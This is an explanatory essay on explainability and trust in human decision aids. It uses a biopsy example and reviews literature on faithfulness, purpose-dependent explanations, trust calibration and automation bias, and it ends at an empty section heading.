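# Explanation and trust in systems that assist human decisions: how the purpose of the activity sets what users need to know

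## What does it mean for a decision aid to be interpretable, explainable or trustworthy?

An assistive system is a machine that advises or supports a person who keeps the decision or shares control. An assistive system that only advises is a decision aid. Hospitals use assistive systems to flag suspicious scans, banks use them to flag suspicious payments, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Other examples are a car that corrects the steering while the driver holds the wheel and a language model that a caseworker consults about a claim.

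People wanted explanations from decision aids before the current technology existed. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Most systems now learn from data, so they often have no such list. Much of the field's vocabulary is about how to understand decisions without one.

### Advising and deciding

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers on people who make decisions with machine advice. In the basic arrangement, the system offers a prediction or recommendation, which the person may follow or ignore. Institutions often prefer this to full automation for safety, ethical and legal reasons.

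The freedom to ignore advice is useful only if the person sometimes has reason to ignore it. Often she does, because she has information the system lacks. A doctor, for example, can see how a patient breathes and hear him describe his symptoms, and the model's inputs may include neither. The person also usually remains responsible for the outcome, whether or not she took the advice.

Her position differs from that of someone who hands a task over. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) is one of several works to make this distinction. It contrasts users of decision support, who must judge case by case how much to use the system, with the user of a self-driving car, who must choose whether to trust the system as a whole. Driver assistance falls between the two.

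An assistive system should at least help a person do better than they would alone, which researchers call augmentation. A harder standard is synergy, or complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

### The biopsy example

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses a simple medical case that illustrates most of these ideas. A physician must decide whether a patient should undergo an invasive biopsy, without knowing whether the disease is present. She has information about the patient, including a chest radiograph. A computer-vision model produces a risk score from the radiograph, and the score may come with an explanation.

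Guo and colleagues assign a value to each outcome. A biopsy is worth 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not doing a biopsy is worth a fixed amount ε, between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease, because nobody finds out without the procedure. If the doctor puts the probability of disease at *p*, a biopsy is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average, so she should order one when *p* is greater than ε. For example, if ε is 0.3, she should order a biopsy for a patient with a 40% risk but not for one with a 15% risk.

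This scoring is crude, since not treating a sick patient gets the same score as not treating a healthy one. But it makes the doctor's problem definite. She wants to know which side of the line this patient falls on, and the aid is useful if it helps her find out.

### Interpretability, explainability and faithfulness

Interpretability is how well a person can follow, from the model itself, how it turns inputs into outputs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, reserve the term "interpretable models" for those whose logic the designers specify openly and keep to a scale that people can handle. Interpretability is a matter of degree, since a decision tree with five questions qualifies but hardly anyone could follow one with five thousand.

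Explainability is the extent to which information about a system can make its behaviour understandable. Often a separate method supplies that information after the model has produced its output, and researchers call such explanations post hoc. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but point out that no interpretable design is known for many modern models, including language models. For these models, post-hoc methods are often the only option.

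An explanation produced by a separate method can misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, contrast a faithful explanation with a justification, which argues that the answer is correct but need not reflect how the model reached it. For example, a paragraph on why a shadow in the lung looks malignant might be right about the patient but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to give any insight, as Moshkovitz and colleagues observe.

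None of this guarantees accuracy. An aid whose only rule is to advise a biopsy for every smoker over sixty would be easy to understand but a poor guide, because it would ignore the radiograph.

The opposite case is an accurate model that nobody can follow. Rosenfeld and Richardson discuss a neural network that compares two pictures and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. Most people cannot understand how it produces the score, but they can compare the pictures and judge whether the score is right. The pictures give users verifiability, the extent to which an explanation lets them check that an answer is correct, even if they learn nothing about the network.

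There is not always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Lai and colleagues note that simple models can compete with deep neural networks when a task has only a few input features. This is little help with radiographs, where the input is a great many pixels.

Authors use these words differently. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) found that several researchers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as equivalent, but more distinguish between them. For Rosenfeld and Richardson, explainability is the understanding that the user actually achieves, so the same screen could make a system explainable to a radiologist but not to her patient. The meaning of "transparency" varies even more. Graziani and colleagues compare it to describing a car. An engineer would think of the pistons and how the parts make up an engine, while a legislator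 would think of what the driver can learn about starting, stopping and steering.

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that these terms are still often used interchangeably. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model screen 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. The figure is approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers' own reading in 88% of 25 spot checks, but an error of that size would still leave papers with such a definition in the minority.

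### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, is the usual starting point for trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude in which the user expects the system to help her reach her goals. The definition applies only when the outcome is uncertain and she could be harmed.

Lee and See quote other authors who define trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, or as the state of being vulnerable. They distinguish these meanings using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of following the system or overriding it.

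Trust in a system can differ from reliance on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, and a tired doctor may follow an aid that she doubts. A questionnaire about trust is therefore not enough to establish how people behave. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means overriding it when it is right.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely whether it deserves a user's trust for a given task. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophy and psychology agree on distinguishing trustworthiness from trust and on relating it to a task. An aid might deserve trust when assessing adult lungs but not children's. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) adds that a user's expertise and personality affect how much she trusts a system, so her trust can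 differ from what the system deserves.

Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew kept trusting the system and did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. People can also trust automation too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and gave up part of the benefit.

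Ideally, people trust a system because it is good. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines this in terms of a contract, which is something the system is explicitly supposed to do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a user's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. To test this, imagine that a hospital installed a version of the biopsy aid that missed twice as many tumours, without telling the doctor. If she would come to trust it less, her trust in the original was warranted. Trust based on the maker's reputation or an attractive interface would probably not change.

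Trustability has no settled meaning, but the nearest established idea is warranted trust. The term is most useful when it means how well the information a system shows lets users tell when to trust it. A very accurate aid can have low trustability in this sense. If it errs on one patient in twenty and its screen looks the same whether it is right or wrong, the doctor cannot tell which cases are the errors.

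### What a system can show

Suppose the disease is lung cancer and the aid advises, "40% risk, order a biopsy." The entries below are invented, but each is a kind of information a system could show beside this advice.

| Kind of information | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A heatmap over the radiograph, brightest on a shadow in the right lung |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier radiographs that resemble this one, with the result of each biopsy |
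| Counterfactual | "With a smooth edge to the shadow, the risk would be 15% and the advice would change." |
| Rule | "Shadow wider than 8 mm and patient over 50: order a biopsy." |
| Confidence | The 40% itself, perhaps with a range of 25% to 60% |
| Overall track record | "Across 2,000 earlier patients, the aid missed 6% of cancers." |
| Supporting evidence | The same patient's radiograph from last year, with no shadow on it |
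| Written rationale | "The shadow is new since last year and its edge is irregular, which raises concern." |

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. The coefficients of a simple linear model supply these scores directly, but a deep network needs a separate method to estimate them. LIME, one of the best known, varies parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around that one case. SHAP scores each input by how much the output changes when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. For an image, the scores are displayed as a heatmap. If the method is faithful, a bright patch on a medical scan marks an area that affected the model's output, which may not be where the disease is.

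A decision aid usually finds similar past cases with a nearest-neighbour search. It retrieves the stored cases closest to the new one, commonly in the model's internal representation, and shows them with their known outcomes. Two radiographs that are close in that representation may not look alike to a radiologist.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. It can alter a feature, as in the table, or present a nearly identical case that received the opposite answer. It only describes how the model behaves. For example, smoothing the edge of a shadow would lower the model's score but would not help the patient.

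Rules take the form "if this, then that". With a decision tree, the rule for one patient is the path her data took through the branches. For opaque models, post-hoc methods such as anchors search for a few conditions that keep the prediction the same even when the other inputs change.

Confidence usually means the probability that a model assigns to its answer. A risk of 40% can be taken at face value only if about 40 of every 100 patients with that score have the disease. Lai and colleagues warn that some deep networks are prone to overconfidence, which misleads doctors who rely on the number.

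Supporting evidence is more about the patient than the model. For example, a clear radiograph from last year helps the doctor check the network's advice, regardless of how the network arrived at it.

A written rationale from a language model is harder to classify because it can contain any of the other kinds of explanation. It may report real influences on the output or point to evidence that the doctor can inspect. It may also be a justification in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense, fluent but unconnected with the computation that produced the 40%. This last risk is obvious when one model scores the image and another writes the rationale.

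Most of these describe a single output, and researchers call them local explanations. The track record is a global description because it covers the whole model. Other global descriptions include the weight each feature carries across all cases, an account of the training data and, for a small decision tree, the complete tree. Which description is adequate depends on what the person wants it for.

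Local and global information cannot replace each other. A doctor who knows that the aid misses 6% of cancers cannot tell from this whether it has missed one in today's patient, and today's heatmap does not show her how often the aid is wrong. Lai and colleagues note that accuracy figures normally come from test data set aside during development, and that performance can shift when the aid is used on different cases. A hospital with older X-ray machines or sicker patients would have to measure the aid's error rate on its own cases.

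## Why should the purpose of the activity decide what counts as an adequate explanation?

A doctor, her patient and an engineer might all ask why the biopsy aid put the patient's risk of lung cancer at 40%. The doctor asks because she must decide whether to order the biopsy. The patient asks after the biopsy has found nothing, because she wants to know why she had to go through it. The engineer, who works for the company that built the aid, asks because he suspects a fault. A heatmap with a bright patch on the right lung might help the doctor a little and give the engineer a place to start, but it would hardly satisfy the patient.

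An explanation answers a question, and the question depends on what the person asking is trying to do. A true answer to one question can be useless as an answer to another. So the same model output may need different explanations for different activities, and nobody can tell whether an explanation is adequate without knowing the activity. Many authors now accept this conclusion, though few have tested it.

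### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the classic version of the argument's first steps in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that the wording of such a question leaves two things open. The first is the contrast, or what the questioner has in mind as the alternative. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, or why he ate it rather than giving it back. The second is the kind of fact that would count as an answer, which van Fraassen calls the relevance relation. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it or that the body needs oxygen.

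He writes a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the fact to be explained, X is a set of alternatives that includes P, and R is the relevance relation. An answer has the form "P, rather than the other members of X, because A", where A is true and bears relation R to P and its alternatives.

For the biopsy aid, P is the fact that this patient scored 40%. The doctor's alternative might be the 15% that is usual for the patient's age, and she counts clinical findings as relevant. The engineer's alternative might be the 15% that last year's version of the aid gave the same radiograph, and he wants to know about changes to the code or the training data. "The shadow has an irregular edge" answers the doctor's question but does not help the engineer, because the old version processed the same edge.

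Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's account of explanation put no limits on what could count as relevant. With a suitable choice of relevance relation, the positions of the planets could explain a death. Anyone who ties explanation to purpose has to deal with this problem.

### One model, three activities

Nyrup and Robinson (2022) apply this line of thought to medical AI in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They describe an explanation as an act of communication that gives an audience some understanding, and they connect understanding with the ability to draw inferences. Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. A man who says he understands his fridge may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, because his purpose is now to repair it.

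On their definition, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires. We can't say how explainable a system is without specifying an audience and a purpose.

Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients with a brain injury will recover consciousness within 12 months. Researchers developed it using brain scans and a few clinical details from patients at a military hospital in Beijing. It was 88% accurate on separate validation data, some of it from another hospital. Eight patients in those data regained consciousness even though doctors had given them scores low enough for their families to legally withdraw life support. The model had predicted seven of these recoveries.

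The model's developers had some reason to call it interpretable. It is a linear function of nine inputs, most of which describe activity in named brain areas or connections between them. Earlier studies had linked some of these areas to disorders of consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson ask whether this makes the model interpretable enough for three activities.

For neuroscientists who want to build on the result, the explanation is largely adequate, because they can see how each input affects the prediction and compare the correlations with previous findings.

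A physician who must decide whether to introduce the model at a hospital with a different population needs to know whether the correlations will hold there. One important predictor is activity in the default mode network, a group of connected brain regions. Depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and long experience of meditation can all affect the network's baseline activity. If these are more common at the new hospital, the predictions could fail for some patients. No further detail about the formula would answer her question, because the missing knowledge is about the brain.

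A physician who uses the model to treat patients needs different information. Suppose the model predicts a score of 18 on a 23-point consciousness scale for one patient and 13 for another. A blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery is negative for the first patient and positive for the second. To decide whom to treat first, the physician must know whether the scan and the blood test measure the same thing. The test adds little to the prediction if the brain activity the model relies on also produces the enzyme, but much more if a separate process produces it. Nyrup and Robinson suggest that clinicians also need practical experience with the model to weigh its predictions well.

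This is a philosophical analysis rather than a study of physicians at work, and the new hospital example assumes that the physician has to decide from an explanation, without testing the model on local patients. A hospital that could test the model first would need much less explanation. Still, the developers have the same grounds for calling the model interpretable in all three activities, and those grounds are sufficient in only one.

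Another of Nyrup and Robinson's examples shows that more information about a model does not always help. A system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using a simple rule that a jam is more likely when there is activity in a certain group of pixels. If those pixels show the turn-off to a road that leads to the junction, people can understand why the rule works and foresee that roadworks might stop it from working. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule is just as simple, but people cannot make sense of it. If they show a car park in another part of the city, people know what the rule refers to but not why it works.

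Nyrup and Robinson also answer the objection about the planets. They accept that if a coma patient's relatives believe in astrology and want only a coherent story about his illness, an astrological explanation would count as good in that context, because it would serve the purpose. But they argue that such contexts are rare, since people nearly always want the story to be true as well. Anyone who objects to comforting relatives with astrology can say that the purpose is wrong, because medical ethics requires doctors to be truthful. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that the theory gives no way to choose between purposes, so people have to argue about that separately.

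### Means and ends

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) argues from a principle of rationality that purpose should decide which explanations are adequate, not merely influence which ones people find satisfying. Given an aim that concerns what someone believes or understands, people ought to adopt certain means if and only if those means further the aim. Explanation methods are means of this kind, so a developer who picks one that does not further the aim has made a mistake by her own standards.

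Buchholz divides the choice of an explanation into four parts. The topic is what needs explaining, such as a single prediction or the whole model. The stakeholder is whoever receives the explanation, the goal is the reason for wanting it, and the instrument is the method that produces it. The first three together determine which instruments are suitable. LIME, for example, was intended for users of a system, while counterfactual explanations were intended for people whose data the system processes.

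The purpose can decide what counts as an adequate explanation only if it is specific. "Show a loan applicant whether the bank made a mistake" rules out many explanations that "explain the model" would allow. Buchholz describes a woman, Anne, who believes that a bank refused her a loan because her salary was too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. To extend his example, suppose the bank told her that a salary of £45,000 would have secured the loan. That could describe the model accurately and still mislead her about what to do. She needs to see the salary figure that the model received.

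On Buchholz's account, different aims do not always require different explanations, because the same means can suit more than one aim. The salary figure on Anne's form would help her challenge the refusal and help an engineer find out why the bank's software accepts implausible entries. So purpose is best understood as setting the standard for judging an explanation. The same explanation may meet the standards of several activities, but someone has to check it against each. Where an activity has a measurable payoff, researchers can use decision theory to measure how much the explanation helps.

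### Who is asking

A common shortcut is to sort explanations by who receives them. As Nyrup and Robinson summarise Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a system's operators need to know what it is doing, meaning how it turns inputs into outputs. The people it makes predictions about need to know why its outputs are appropriate, meaning which correlations in the world make them reliable. The patient in the biopsy example would want to know whether shadows like hers tend to be cancer.

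In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer, Oster and colleagues distinguish users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. They reviewed more than 100 publications and listed 29 things these groups want, from usability to legal compliance. When a publication did not name a group, they mostly used common sense to assign one.

In their model of how explanations work, a method supplies information, the information changes what a person understands, and the new understanding affects whether she gets what she wanted. The context influences the last two steps. Separating these steps helps to locate failures. A heatmap may be wrong, the doctor may misread it, or she may read it correctly but it makes no difference to her decision about the biopsy.

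Researchers had tested little of this by 2021. Langer and colleagues list 78 sources that connect explanation with trust. Of these, 67 did not test the connection empirically, two found evidence for it, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

Sorting explanations by user group is difficult because people often have several purposes at once. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give the example of an expert user who wants to know both whether a model complies with regulation and whether to act on one of its predictions. This is a good objection to giving each group its own explanation, but it is weaker if purposes belong to activities. A doctor who decides on a biopsy in the morning and defends the decision to a colleague in the afternoon needs different information each time, and she doesn't need it all on one screen. McDermid and colleagues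 likewise distinguish explanations needed before, alongside and after a prediction. Activities can still conflict, since recording everything a later reviewer might want could slow the doctor down, and someone has to decide which activity takes priority.

Another objection is that people may deserve reasons whatever they intend to do with them. A patient who doesn't plan to complain and has no treatment left to choose may still feel that the hospital owes her an explanation out of respect. McDermid and colleagues note that philosophers count good reasons for a decision as a kind of explanation, because they can justify the decision to the people it affects. Technical explanation methods do not provide such reasons. A method can show that a model gives great weight to the edge of a shadow, which the model does because this improved its accuracy in training. The people who built the medical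 device would still have to defend building it that way.

The hospital may well owe the patient an explanation out of respect, but what counts as an explanation still depends on its purpose. She should be able to judge whether the hospital treated her properly, even if she never acts on that judgment. Nyrup and Robinson's account can accommodate this because it includes purposes that the audience *should* be able to achieve, whether or not they want to. But if judging one's treatment counts as a purpose, almost any reason for explaining something could count as one too, which makes the theory less informative. The theory still rules out giving the patient a heatmap as an explanation. Legal duties to explain may add other requirements.

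### Seven purposes

The table applies the argument to the biopsy aid. The last column matters most because it describes what to measure to find out whether an explanation worked.

| Purpose | Question | Information that answers it | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding one case | Is this patient's risk high enough for a biopsy? | Earlier scans, a reliable probability, and a list of what the model did not take into account | The doctor makes better biopsy decisions with the information than without it |
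| Debugging | Why does the aid miss these tumours? | Patterns across many errors, and the training images behind them | A repair removes the errors on new radiographs and causes no others |
| Auditing | Does the aid perform as its maker claims, for every group of patients? | Error rates by group and hospital, and an account of the training data | Auditors find the faults that exist and pass systems that are sound |
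| Scientific discovery | Has the model found a sign of cancer that medicine does not know? | The features it uses across all cases, in terms that researchers can relate to biology | The new sign predicts cancer in an independent study |
| Contesting a result | Did the hospital refuse me a biopsy by mistake? | The data it used about me, the rule it applied, and what would have changed the result | Patients find real errors and get them corrected |
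| Answering for a decision | Was it reasonable to follow the aid? | A record of what the aid showed, what the doctor knew and who approved the aid | An independent reviewer can reconstruct the decision and judge it |
| Learning a skill | What should I look for in a radiograph? | Pairs of similar images with different diagnoses, with the difference pointed out | The trainee reads new radiographs better with the aid switched off |

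Debugging can use the same tool as diagnosis, but it is a very different activity. A doctor has one patient and does not know whether that patient has cancer, whereas an engineer can collect hundreds of radiographs on which the aid went wrong, with the correct diagnosis for each, and can alter the model. He looks for patterns in the heatmaps. If the bright patches keep falling on a metal marker that technicians at one hospital place beside the patient, the model may have learned to recognise the hospital. He can then remove the marker from the images, retrain the model and see whether the errors disappear. A heatmap that misleads him one time in five is still useful because retraining will expose a false lead, a check the doctor does not have before she decides.

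Debugging also requires the power to change the system. As Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, a developer may use an explanation to adjust a model's parameters or training data, while a domain expert may want to impose a safety rule but lack the authority to retrain the model.

Interviews provide some direct evidence that people want information so that they can take particular actions. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors, who imagined using an AI system to choose drug doses, and five teachers, who imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. Their answers connected 12 categories of information with 60 actions. Some actions took place on the screen, such as opening a patient's record, some took place away from it, such as calling a pharmacist, and some were only changes in the person's thinking. One doctor,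 asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, said, "I think I would trust the application more." The sample is small, and people's predictions of what they would do may be wrong.

The explanations researchers usually discuss cover the seven purposes unevenly. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (2023), Mansi and Riedl sorted the information described in earlier surveys into ten categories. Almost every survey discussed the model's fairness and comparisons between cases. At most two mentioned who was responsible for the model or what assumptions about users were built into it, information that someone would need in order to answer for a decision.

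### A test in three scenarios

If purpose matters, a method that works well in one setting should sometimes fail in another. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), looked for such differences in experiments with 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. After screening, about 240 participants remained in each of three scenarios:

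- **Finding a bias.** An image classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Learning an expert's strategy.** A classifier separated the leaves of two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape.
- **Understanding failures.** A classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Participants studied five images together with the classifier's answers. Some also saw heatmaps from one of six feature attribution methods. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images, shown without heatmaps. They did this three times. Each person saw only one kind of heatmap or none, so nobody could apply what they had learned from one kind to another. A control group saw heatmaps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier.

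Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the people without heatmaps and combined the results of the three rounds. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
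| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The heatmaps helped most with the huskies and wolves. In the last round, people without heatmaps predicted the classifier's answer 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were all significantly better than no heatmap. For the leaves, the effects were smaller, and only Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

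Colin and colleagues emphasize that Saliency was among the worst methods for the first task and the best for the second. This ranking means little, since five of the six methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13 on the leaves. Grad-CAM's drop from 1.34 to 0.90 is harder to dismiss.

They suggest that heatmaps show where a classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. A bright patch on the snow behind a husky makes it obvious that the classifier is relying on the snow, but a bright patch on a fox's ear leaves it unclear whether the classifier responds to the ear's length, shape or colour. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. The idea is plausible, but three sets of images are not many to test it on.

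This experiment only partly supports the claim about purpose. The images, the classifiers and the difficulty all changed between scenarios, so any of them could have caused the differences. The participants always had the same task, predicting the classifier's answer, which is not quite what any activity in the table of purposes requires. An engineer, for example, wants to repair the bias, and a student of botany wants to recognise the leaves herself. To isolate the effect of purpose, an experiment would have to keep the model, images and explanations the same and give people different tasks. Colin and colleagues do show that success with one problem is weak evidence of success with another.

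Their results also bear on the objection that an explanation must be faithful whatever its purpose. They measured faithfulness by removing the pixels each heatmap ranked as most important and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people than the others, and some of the least useful were among the most faithful.

Faithfulness still matters. The measure is only one of several, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. They also hold that an explanation which claims to reflect a model must be consistent with how the model behaves. This is surely right, because an engineer who follows a false account of the model will repair the wrong thing.

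But some explanations, such as last year's radiograph, do not describe the model at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. An explanation should be accurate about whatever it is about, but whether it has to be about the model depends on the question it answers.

An explanation can be accurate without being useful. A counterfactual may correctly state that the model would have approved a loan if the applicant were ten years younger, but she cannot act on that information.

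### What researchers build and what people use

Research on explanation has mostly produced new methods. Of the 617 machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 77% proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, and only 11% included a user study. About three-quarters claimed to demonstrate a concrete use, such as debugging a model or improving its performance. So most researchers have a purpose in mind, but few check with people whether the explanation serves it. These figures are approximate and exclude conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

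Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. They could name more than one goal:

| Goal of the explanations | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| Debugging and improving models | 52.9% |
| Complying with regulations | 8.8% |

On average, each respondent chose about 1.8 of these purposes, so having more than one is normal. Yet the purpose often had little to do with the choice of method. Among their reasons for choosing a method, 52.9% of respondents gave ease of implementation or good documentation, and 47.1% gave popularity. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which is what one would expect of people who have not decided what the explanation should achieve.

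Even so, 76.5% reported that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. This is some evidence that the methods are useful, although people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. About 70% of the respondents worked in universities, so the survey provides little evidence about hospitals or banks.

"Enhancing trust" is a doubtful purpose in this list. It is often an aim of a system's suppliers rather than its users, and a persuasive but false explanation could achieve it. The doctor wants to make the right decision about the biopsy, and sometimes that means trusting the aid less.

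The last objection is that research into how models work may not need a user. Many scientists study the internal workings of neural networks to understand them, so asking which doctor or loan applicant will benefit seems beside the point. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree, and they exempt this research from their criticism. Its explanations can still be judged by purpose, because understanding a model can itself be a purpose. The audience is other scientists, and the test is whether the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do under new conditions.

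A different test applies once researchers offer the same explanation as a practical tool. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break down a network's internal activity into features that people may be able to recognise as concepts. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which simpler methods steered a model's behaviour better than these features did. These results are a good reason not to rely on the features for control, but they don't settle how much scientists can learn about the network from them.

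## How is trust in an assistive system built, and how does it go wrong?

Raising people's trust in a system helps only when they trust it less than it deserves. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Their review describes what trust in a machine depends on and how it can fail to match what the machine can do.

### What trust rests on

Trust can rest on what a system does, how it works or why its designers built it. Lee and See call these bases performance, process and purpose. Their "purpose" covers only what the designers intended the system for and whether people are using it that way, so it is narrower than the user's aim in asking for information.

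| Basis of trust | Information that feeds it | Example for the biopsy aid |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: what it does | Past results, and how they vary between situations | "Across 2,000 earlier patients, the aid missed 6% of cancers." |
| Process: how it works | The method and its intermediate results, in a form the user can follow | The outline that the aid drew around a shadow before scoring it |
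| Purpose: why it was built | The designers' intention and the range of uses they had in mind | "Designed for adults with no previous lung surgery" |

People judge one another on similar grounds. A system's performance corresponds roughly to a colleague's ability, its process to her integrity and its purpose to her goodwill. The comparison is weakest for purpose. A machine has no intentions of its own, so a user who trusts it because of its purpose is trusting its designers.

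Trust between people often starts with predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith. In one experiment, trust in automation developed in the opposite order, contrary to what some researchers had expected. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it, and judged its dependability and predictability later. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available. A doctor on her first day with the aid, for example, has the maker's description but no experience of its errors.

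Trust that has only one basis is fragile. If the doctor knows only the aid's track record, a run of errors leaves her with no reason to keep using it. If she also knows how the aid works, she may be able to trace the errors to a faulty scanner. People also infer one basis from another, and they can be wrong. An aid that had learned to recognise one hospital's metal marker could produce a long run of correct answers, which the doctor could mistake for evidence of a sound method.

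People given accurate information can still trust a system too much or too little. According to Lee and See, people sometimes weigh the evidence, but they also rely on the system's reputation or the category it seems to belong to, and most of all on how they feel about it. Their feelings affect their reasoning more than the reverse.

### When trust is well placed

Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's capability. Its resolution is how finely the user distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right on 90% of sharp radiographs and 70% of blurred ones, and a hospital produces equal numbers of each. A doctor who expects the aid to be right 80% of the time on every image is calibrated on average, but her trust has no resolution. She will rely on the aid too much for blurred images and too little for sharp ones.

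Specificity is how closely trust follows the reliability of each part of a system and changes in that reliability over time. If the aid finds shadows well but estimates risk badly, the doctor should trust the shadows it marks but doubt its percentages. If the aid's accuracy changes when the hospital installs a new scanner, her trust should change then too. People's trust can be quite specific. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

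Since no automation is completely reliable, Lee and See want it to be "trustable", meaning that it helps people develop trust with good calibration, resolution and specificity. They suggest that a simpler system might sometimes be preferable to a more capable one that users cannot judge. They leave open the empirical question of how often this is true.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

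*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an early experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

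Each student faced 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one.

Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious each kind of error is. In a real cockpit, one overlooked engine failure could do more harm than many missed radio calls.

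Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the published version of the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. The experiment alone cannot support that warning, because the participants were students and the aid erred on 12 events in 100. But Lee and See describe related experiments in which people with several tasks failed to notice when reliable automation went wrong. Experienced pilots also failed to notice, and the same happened when faults were infrequent. Researchers have found automation bias among clinicians too.

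A trusting personality does not seem to be the cause. In one study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Workload is a better explanation, because people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. Responsibility may also matter. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

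Overtrust can also reinforce itself. People check a trusted system less often, so they notice fewer of its faults and trust it more.

### Losing trust after errors

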